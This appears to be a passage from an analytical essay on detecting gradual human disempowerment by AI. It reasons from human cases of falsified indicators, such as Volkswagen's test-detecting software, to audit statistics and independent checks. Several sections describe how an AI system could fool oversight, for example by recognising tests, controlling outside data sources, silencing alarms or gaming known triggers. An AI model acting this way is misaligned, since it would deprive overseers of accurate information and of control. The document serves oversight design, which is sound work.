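Once Chinese officials could no longer just write down lower pollution readings, some of them changed the air that reached the sensors. They commonly sprayed water near monitoring stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low, and put it back when pollution rose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes these methods and what happened after the central government tried to stop them.

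In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces so that the firms would have few ties to local officials. But the cities could still buy other goods and services from the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had given its firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

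After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite measurements did not change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the improvement from the reform. Anything above 100% would leave a city worse off than before the reform. The false readings also led officials to take less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station, including some of the worst polluters, and more against distant firms, which tended to be smaller and cleaner.

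Volkswagen improved its software for detecting emissions tests before any outsider had found it. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They made the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, because it stays still when a car is tested on rollers. The company installed this change in existing cars through updates that it described to customers as improvements.

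After the road tests revealed the gap, Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the cause while appearing to cooperate. Employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers than on the road. As the company prepared to confess, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them.

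The California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) jointly made the scheme public in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A week later the EPA told all car makers that it was adding tests to look for similar software, in a statement reprinted in Green Living Guy's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that Volkswagen also had to start testing its own cars on the road, with the type of equipment used to catch it.

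### How long exposure took

| Managed figure | When management began | When an outside source contradicted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine inflation | January 2007 | By March 2008, on Cavallo's website | The deception lasted until 2015 |
| Growth in autocracies | Some time in 1992–2013, or earlier | December 2017, in a draft paper | Economists had a reason to use other measures, but no single government had to answer |
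| Pollution in Chinese cities | Probably after 2005 | From 2013, as monitors became automatic | Readings became more accurate, then officials found new ways to lower them |
| Volkswagen's emissions | 2006, when engineers designed the software | March 2014 | Volkswagen confessed in September 2015 |

Argentines quickly noticed that their official inflation rate was wrong. By the end of 2007, expected inflation in surveys had reached 30%, while the official rate was below 10%. But the official figures stayed wrong for years. Volkswagen's emissions scheme, by contrast, ran for almost eight years before anyone outside the company measured the gap between test and road emissions, and then ended within 18 months.

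Argentine shoppers had their own evidence that the official price index was wrong, because they paid the prices every week. Drivers could not see the nitrogen oxides coming from their officially certified cars. But the difference in how long it took to act has more to do with power than with what the public could see. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) could stop Volkswagen from selling new cars in California, while nobody in Argentina could force the government to correct its figures.

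Eight years is a long time to wait for an indicator of disempowerment. Christiano's story of clean reports spans three years, and it would be over before a check as slow as the one on Volkswagen produced a result.

### The cases nobody found

We know about these four cases because the checks worked. Schemes that were never exposed don't appear in the record, so the record makes exposure look easier and faster than it is. Suppose there are 100 crude schemes, each with a 20% chance of exposure each year, and 100 careful ones, each with a 1% chance. After ten years, about 89 of the crude schemes and 10 of the careful ones would have been exposed. Anyone who studied only those would conclude that most schemes are crude, although about 90 careful ones would still be running.

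Luck played a part even in the cases that were exposed. Volkswagen's cars had been on sale for years when Horiba, a maker of measuring equipment, first contacted the West Virginia team about the project in November 2012, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall. The team asked for about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), who worked on the study and writes that "Serendipity played a major role". A test of three cars could easily have missed the cheating. If one model in five had been rigged, three models chosen at random would have included no rigged ones about half the time.

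Regulators can also suspect the right problem and still accept a false assurance. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve Audi's larger diesel engines until the company confirmed that the engines did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. These engines also had cheating software, but the EPA did not accuse the companies of this until November.

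Studies that examine everybody, instead of following up a suspicion, suffer less from this bias. Martinez's comparison covered most of the world's countries. The ICCT (2014), the research organisation that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, later analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars. Zou (2021) used satellites to study American areas where pollution monitors run only one day in six, on a known schedule. The air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the reductions.

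Even these broad studies can examine only quantities that someone has found a second, outside way to measure. That probably excludes much of human influence.

### What changes when the manager is an AI system

The people who managed the figures in these cases were no more capable than the people who checked them. They controlled few of the ways the truth could get out, and they often failed to foresee the check that exposed them. A highly capable AI system might differ in all three respects.

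Argentina's officials managed their inflation figures crudely. When a farmers' strike caused food shortages in March 2008, online food prices jumped, but the official basic-food index hardly moved. The government also let the GDP deflator, a price index for the whole economy, rise much faster than consumer prices, because otherwise its figures would have shown real growth above 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed. A more capable government would have copied the jump in food prices and made the deflator and the consumer price index agree, but anybody could still have compared supermarket prices with an old receipt. A second source can therefore expose whoever manages the figures, even if they are cleverer than the people checking, as long as they don't also control that source.

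AI systems might control the data that outside checks rely on. If they set a supermarket's prices and ran its website, they could recognise a price-collecting program and show it lower prices than customers pay. Satellite images also pass through a lot of software before an economist sees them. Even without tampering, night lights could become a worse measure of economic activity, because a factory with no workers hardly needs lighting. Receipts that people collect by hand would be safer, though they would cover far fewer goods than Cavallo's software did.

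Surprise is also less reliable when whoever manages the figures is capable. Volkswagen's engineers planned for a published laboratory test, but a better planner would have prepared for road tests too, since the portable equipment already existed. In Zou's study, even ordinary officials in American cities adapted to a known monitoring schedule. A check that depends on not being anticipated would probably fail against advanced AI.

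Random checks are more reliable. If regulators had regularly borrowed customers' cars at random and tested them on the road, Volkswagen would have had to keep its exhaust clean almost all the time, which was the purpose of the law. But random checks can fail when a system can detect them while they are happening. A car that detected the measuring equipment on board could cut its emissions for that one trip, just as some AI models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

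Under the Chinese reform, the firms that ran the monitors were formally independent and paid by the central government, but their other business with the cities was enough to compromise them. This risk applies at least as strongly to a firm that audits an AI developer while depending on it for models or contracts.

China's experience is also evidence against assuming that human records are more trustworthy than automated ones. Officials benefited from low readings, so automatic monitors, which had no such incentive, gave more accurate ones. An automated source with nothing to gain could be a useful check on people, and perhaps on other AI systems. The danger is a system that both handles the readings and benefits from what they show.

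Volkswagen's scheme also depended on people who might refuse to take part. Some engineers objected as early as 2006, and an employee eventually told the regulators. A scheme run by many copies of one AI system might include nobody who would object or report it. Human staff or a rival's AI could still expose it, but only if they had access to the evidence.

All four governments and firms managed a figure without propping up the thing it was supposed to measure. Argentina's prices were still rising and Volkswagen's cars were still dirty on the road, so a second measurement could reveal the difference. These cases therefore give no reason to expect outside data to expose a labour share that was itself propped up.

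Exposure also helps only if somebody can act on it. By the end of 2007 many Argentines knew that the official inflation rate was false, but the government kept publishing false figures for years. People who learned from an accurate outside source that they had lost their influence over AI systems might also be unable to act, because a power like CARB's to refuse a certificate is part of the influence they would have lost.

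## What a partly independent indicator is worth

Cavallo was able to expose Argentina's false inflation figures because his supermarket prices had never passed through the statistics office. If he had worked only from the office's own totals, he would have had nothing to compare them with. Information theory sets a precise limit on what anyone can recover from a source like those totals, however well they analyse it.

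### What later stages cannot restore

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it as

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows *Y*. A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty.

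Let *X* be whether people have lost their influence, *Y* the data after an AI system has sorted them, and *Z* a newspaper's account of those data. If the newspaper has no other source, *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, and the data processing inequality applies:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

A later stage cannot restore information about the world that an earlier stage lost. This follows because a reader with both the data and the article knows at least as much about *X* as a reader with only the article, and the article adds nothing for someone who already has the data. The data alone must therefore be at least as informative as the article.

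A stage can distort a reading without losing information. If Argentina's officials had always published exactly a third of the true inflation rate, readers who knew this could have recovered it by multiplying by three. A stage loses information when different conditions produce the same reading, for example when an AI system reports that all is well whether or not people still have influence.

AI analysis can still help people a lot. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) notes that an encrypted text has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, yet people can use it only after decryption. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and shows that computation can create information in this sense. An AI system that finds a pattern in ten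 million payslips may therefore tell people something they could never have worked out. The system can't do this if an earlier one has replaced the payslips, because processing cannot "create information out of thin air", as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) puts it.

### More judges of the same evidence

Adding indicators does not get around the limit if they all share the faulty stage. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a similar result for juries. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is right more often than not and they err independently. Dietrich and List object that jurors all see the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair can mislead a thousand jurors as easily as twelve. In their model,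 as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and gets no higher.

Suppose people start with even odds on whether disempowerment is under way. A shared AI stage always reports "all is well" when that is true, and does so 20% of the time when it is false. Out of 100 cases with disempowerment and 100 without, the stage gives 20 false "all is well" reports and 100 true ones. After such a report, the chance of disempowerment is therefore 20/120, or about 17%.

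Suppose several indicators draw on that stage, and each misreports its output one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance of disempowerment is 22% after one favourable indicator, 17.3% after two and 16.7% after three. A million more would still leave it at 16.7%, because extra indicators can compensate for errors in individual indicators but not for errors in the stage they share. People began with one bit of uncertainty, and the stage's report removes 0.61 bits on average, so indicators that rely only on that report cannot remove more.

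Dietrich and List also consider reasonable doubt. If a court requires 95% certainty and the evidence can never justify more than 90%, even a unanimous jury of ten million isn't enough to convict. Likewise, clean reports from this stage alone could never reassure people who want the chance of disempowerment to be below 5% before they relax.

Panels of AI judges have a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth

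*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even more overlap among stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on one benchmark, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models shared few errors with much smaller open models (a correlation of 0.07), and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

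A weak source can therefore add a lot of information if its errors differ from those of the other sources. It doesn't always make the majority verdict more accurate, though. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three strong models. These errors were also ordinary mistakes rather than the result of deception, and a system trying to conceal something might easily fool the small models.

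### Adding one crude alarm

Suppose people also have a crude indicator that does not pass through the shared AI stage, such as a hand-counted poll on whether they can get decisions changed. It raises an alarm in 70% of cases where disempowerment is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. Assume that, whether or not disempowerment is real, the poll's errors are independent of that stage's errors.

The calculation is easiest in odds. The new odds of disempowerment are the current odds times the probability of the evidence if disempowerment is real, divided by its probability if it isn't. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

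- A clean report from the shared stage gives 1 × 0.2/1 = 0.2, or 17%.
- A clean report and an outside alarm give 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4, or 58%.
- A clean report and outside silence give 0.2 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.067, or 6%.

Now suppose that when disempowerment is real, there is a 50% chance that something silences the outside indicator, regardless of what happens at the shared stage. The indicator then raises an alarm in only 35% of real cases. After an alarm, the odds of disempowerment are 0.2 × 0.35/0.1 = 0.7, a probability of 41%. After silence, they are 0.2 × 0.65/0.9 = 0.144, a probability of 13%.

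| After a clean report from the shared stage | Nobody can silence the outside indicator | Silenced in half of real cases, at random | Silenced whenever the shared stage gives a false clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside alarm | 58% | 41% | 0% |
| Outside silence | 6% | 13% | 18% |

Random silencing makes an alarm weaker evidence, but 41% is still far above 17%. Silence loses more of its value as evidence, because it now lowers the chance by about four points instead of ten.

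The right-hand column drops the assumption of independence. If one AI system controls both the shared stage and the outside indicator, it can silence the indicator whenever the shared stage is wrong. Any alarm after a clean report would then be false. Silence would be slightly more worrying than having no outside indicator, because the indicator would sometimes sound by mistake when the shared stage is right but never sound when it is wrong. The outside indicator is therefore worth much less if whoever manages the shared stage can also interfere with it.

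These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but changing them shows which matter most. If the shared stage reports "all is well" every time, its report is uninformative and the chance stays at 50%. Only the crude indicator can then change that figure. An alarm raises it to 88%, and silence lowers it to 25%. So even if the strong conclusion is right about every AI-mediated indicator, one source outside them can still be informative.

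Avoiding false alarms also matters more than catching every real case. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise the probability that an alarm is real from 58% to 88%, while detecting all real cases instead of 70% would raise it only to 67%. The starting estimate matters too. Someone who started at 10% would fall to about 2% after the clean report and then rise to only 13% after the alarm, which is a good reason to look again but perhaps not to shut anything down.

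Several weak indicators can make up for the lack of a good one. Suppose there are five outside indicators, each silenced in half of real cases, independently of the others, and people respond only if at least two sound an alarm. At least two would do so in 57% of real cases and 8% of false ones. Two or more alarms would raise the probability of a real case from 17% to 58%, as much as an alarm from one indicator that nobody can silence. Fewer than two would lower it to about 9%.

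### Whether varied evidence is always better

According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, independent sources confirm a hypothesis more strongly than repeated reports from one source, but the thesis has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, imagine an instrument that is either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth. Two positive reports on the same question are stronger evidence from two such instruments than from one only if

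1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0.

Let *r* be 0.3 and *a* be 0.2, and let the instruments test the hypothesis directly. Starting from even odds, two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability to 92%, while one positive report from each of two instruments raises it to 91%. A randomiser would give a positive report only one time in five, so two in a row from the same instrument are evidence that it works.

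For disempowerment, the exception applies to some alarms but to almost no good news. A broken or silenced indicator rarely sounds an alarm, so two alarms from one source can be slightly stronger evidence than one alarm from each of two sources. But a managed indicator reports that all is well nearly every time, so for good news *a* is close to 1, and the condition holds whenever *a* is above one half. People who want reassurance therefore get better evidence from a different source than from a second reading of the same one.

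Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that a bad source is usually biased in one direction rather than random. If an unreliable instrument always gives the same answer, a second report from it adds nothing. With the same numbers, two reports from one instrument then leave the probability at 76%, while one report from each of two independent instruments still gives 91%. Under this assumption, fully independent sources provide stronger support than fully dependent ones, but Claveau found new exceptions among partly independent sources. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent and that the exceptions disappear under a better one.

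Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, describe an exception that matters for large sets of indicators. In their example, a source is 75% likely to be reliable and leans towards negative reports when it isn't. It looks for a sign that appears in a third of cases when the hypothesis is true and in 1% when it is false. One report of the sign raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. If the same source then reports a different sign, just as rare, the probability drops to 67%, because bias now explains the two reports better than luck does. An AI-run statistical office that announced record wages, strike victories and successful appeals in one year might therefore deserve less trust than one that announced a single piece of good news. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

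*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, by Osimani and Landes, finds a considerably smaller range of exceptions when reliable sources make some random errors and biased ones are sometimes right. Their summary, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, gives the example of a drug study that a sponsor may have biased. Repeating the same kind of study is better than trying a different kind only if the biased study would distinguish good drugs from bad ones better than the unbiased one would. A managed indicator would hardly ever meet that condition.

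Few people could defend a single figure for the chance of disempowerment, and many would give a range such as 5% to 40%. *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Landes and Destercke, 2025) shows that, with such ranges, the thesis that varied evidence is better could mean either that it confirms the hypothesis more strongly or that it reduces the uncertainty more. Each version fails in some cases. So independence is a good default when choosing indicators, but people still need to ask how each source would behave if it were faulty.

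### How many records to check by hand

A hand check can make the shared stage itself more trustworthy. If a share *p* of its records contains an alteration that a person would recognise, *n* random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 2%, checking 150 records gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If *p* is 0.2%, the same chance requires about 1,500 checks. As with ballots, the total number of records hardly affects the number of checks needed.

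A check that finds nothing makes the stage's clean report more reassuring. Suppose that ten of the 20 false clean reports came from altering at least 2% of the records, and the other ten from something a hand check can't detect, such as propped-up pay. The check would catch about 9.5 of the ten alterations on average. If an honest stage always passes the check, the chance of disempowerment after a clean report and a clean check is 10.5/110.5, or about 9.5%, down from 17%. More hand checks could lower it only to about 9%, because the ten cases they can't detect would remain.

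Ordinary mistakes make alterations harder to spot, since one wrong record no longer proves anything. Suppose that 6% of records are normally wrong, which is the Census Bureau's error rate for automatic job codes, and that alterations raise this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, people need to check

[(1.645√(0.06 × 0.94) + 0.842√(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.02]² ≈ 960

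records. At five minutes each, that is 80 hours of work. The formula assumes that the office already knows the normal error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 2,000 records in each sample.

Recording the direction of each error can reduce the number of checks needed. Honest mistakes might make the indicator look better about as often as they make it look worse, so 3% of records would normally have errors that make it look better. If all the alterations make it look better, that share rises to 5%, and about 540 checks are enough to detect the change.

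A cautious system could alter fewer records. A rise from 6% to 6.5% would take about 14,000 checks to detect, which few offices would pay for every year. But false entries in one record out of 200 can't move a total very far unless a few large records, such as the payrolls of the largest employers, make up most of it. Auditors can deal with this by making each record's chance of selection proportional to the money in it.

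### Correcting an AI reading with a few human ones

People can also use hand checks to correct an AI reading, much as archaeologists might test a dating method on artefacts that have their dates chiselled into them, an example from Bovens and Hartmann. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, does this by combining many AI answers with a few human ones. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to surveys. In its basic form, the estimate is

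(average AI answer on all records) + (average of human answer minus AI answer on the checked records).

Suppose an AI system sorts a million official decisions and reports that people made 60% of them. Investigators examine 1,000 of these at random and find that the system wrongly credited people with 9% of them and AI with 1%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate by eight points to 52%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. If the investigators had used only their own findings from the 1,000 decisions, the margin would have been 3.1 points, and they would have needed to examine about 2,700 decisions to reduce it to 1.9.

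The estimate is unbiased even when the AI is biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that investigators can give the AI's answers less weight, and that with a suitable weight the result is at least as precise as one from the human sample alone. If the AI's answers are worthless, the indicator still works, but it needs as many human answers as it would without the AI. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many human answers a study will need.

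However, the method assumes that the checked records are typical of the rest, so selecting them requires the same precautions as an election audit. Otherwise the correction could be zero, and the human check would appear to confirm the false 60%.

### Deterrence, triggers and time

A source outside the shared stage makes a false reading harder to produce. An AI system that controls the payroll data can easily change a number, but if 50 noticeboards show the results of a paper poll, it also has to influence the interviewers, the forms or the people answering. Each of these attempts could fail or leave a witness.

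The expense may deter a system from trying. Suppose it gains *B* from a false reading that nobody catches, loses *C* if people catch it, and faces a probability *d* of getting caught. The attempt doesn't pay if

*dC* > (1 − *d*)*B*.

If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty worth just over 5% of the gain is enough to deter the system, but at 35% the penalty has to be almost twice the gain. Deterrence also requires that the system anticipate the penalty and that people be able to impose it.

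Checks can work even if the systems don't anticipate them, because they remove the systems they catch. In the earlier example of selection, a habit of keeping well-paid people in unnecessary jobs gained 20% on its rivals each round. If checks removed more than one in six of the systems with such a habit each round, the habit would become rarer. But systems whose version of the habit the checks miss would remain, so the same checks would catch less over time. Changing how the checks work now and then would help.

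People should also decide in advance which reading will trigger which response. An indicator helps them decide how to act only if some reading would change what they do. If missing a real loss of influence is nine times as bad as responding needlessly, people should respond whenever the chance of a real loss is above 10%. After the shared stage's clean report the chance is 17%, so they would respond. If an outside indicator that nobody can suppress then raised no alarm, the chance would fall to 6% and they would not need to respond. But if the indicator is suppressed in half of real cases, the chance is 13% when it raises no alarm and 41% when it does. People would respond either way, so the indicator has no value for this decision.

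If responding had greater downsides and only made sense above 30%, the same half-silenced indicator would be useful again, because people would do nothing at 17% but respond if an alarm raised the probability to 41%. A compromised indicator can therefore be worth having as a warning even if its silence is not reassuring.

A good trigger is a condition that anyone can check against a tally, such as "fewer than half of those who challenged a decision met someone who could change it". A probability is a worse choice because estimating one takes judgement, which AI advisers could influence. If AI systems know the trigger, they could try to manipulate the indicator it depends on. People could make this harder by rolling dice after the results are in to choose which of five indicators will count that year, so that a system would have to manipulate all five.

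Partial independence can also gain time. Suppose each outside indicator has a 20% chance every year of coming under AI control. A single indicator then lasts five years on average, the longer-lasting of two lasts 7.2 years, and the longest-lasting of three lasts 8.7 years. The extra time could be enough for people to notice a trend and act on it before AI systems can manage all the indicators. The gain disappears if a single advance brings all three under control at once, so the indicators are better chosen to fail for different reasons, such as a poll that depends on interviewers and a test of control that depends on a city's right to cancel a contract.

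*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists measuring how well interventions work as a research priority for gradual disempowerment. Just after a government restricts AI in its ministries, AI systems might gain the most from convincing it that its officials have regained their influence.

### When silence reassures people too much

An indicator that somebody secretly manipulates might be worse than none, because people who trust it stop looking. China's old pollution figures probably did harm in this way.

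In the example, the harm comes from misjudging how often something silences the indicator. People who think nobody can silence it conclude from its silence that the chance of disempowerment is 6%, and with a threshold of 10% they relax. If it is in fact silenced in half of real cases, the chance is 13% and they should have responded. In general, if something silences the indicator in a share *s* of real cases, silence after a clean report gives odds of

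0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)/0.9.

Silence brings the chance below 10% only if *s* is less than about 29%. Above about 86%, silence is mildly bad news.

The objection is therefore right about people who take the indicator's silence at face value. But they could keep the indicator and give its silence less weight, so the objection doesn't show that they would be better off without it. This is hard in practice because few people remember to discount good news but not bad. An organisation that runs such an indicator could print the discount next to the result, along with its best guess at *s*.

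Counting false alarms could also help reveal whether an indicator is being manipulated. If a working indicator gives a false alarm in one reading out of ten, it has only a 4% chance of giving none in 30 independent readings. A long record without false alarms is therefore a reason to inspect the indicator. Whoever manipulated it carefully would let an occasional false alarm through, but each one would make people look more closely for a while.

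The worst case is an indicator that replaces other sources. If a government stopped its in-person survey because an AI-run index seemed to measure the same thing, it would lose its only way to detect a fault in the index. Continuing the survey, even with a small sample, is probably the cheapest protection against false assurance.

### When nobody can act on the alarm

Detection becomes useless once disempowerment is permanent, because people could then learn of their position from an alarm but would have no power to change it.

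But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats influence as a scale from 0 to 1, and people partway down still have some means of recovery. An indicator's worth therefore depends on whether it sounds early enough. Suppose people have an 80% chance of reversing a loss of influence if they act this year, and that chance halves every three years. A perfect indicator that sounds in six years gives them a 20% chance of recovery. The crude indicator, silenced in half of real cases, has only a 35% chance of sounding this year, but if people act on it, their overall chance of recovery is 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%. If nobody can silence it, their chance of recovery is 56%.

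Such an alarm may be false, so early responses should be modest and reversible, such as a larger check done by hand, a month of running an office without its AI system, or a pause before installing the next one. These responses also show whether people still have the power to act, which they would otherwise have to assume.

The objection remains strong where nobody has the authority to respond, as Argentina's independent economists found. A city can act on a bad reading if it can cancel its traffic contract and still employs people who know how to run the lights. If it has given up both, even a perfectly independent indicator would be of little use.
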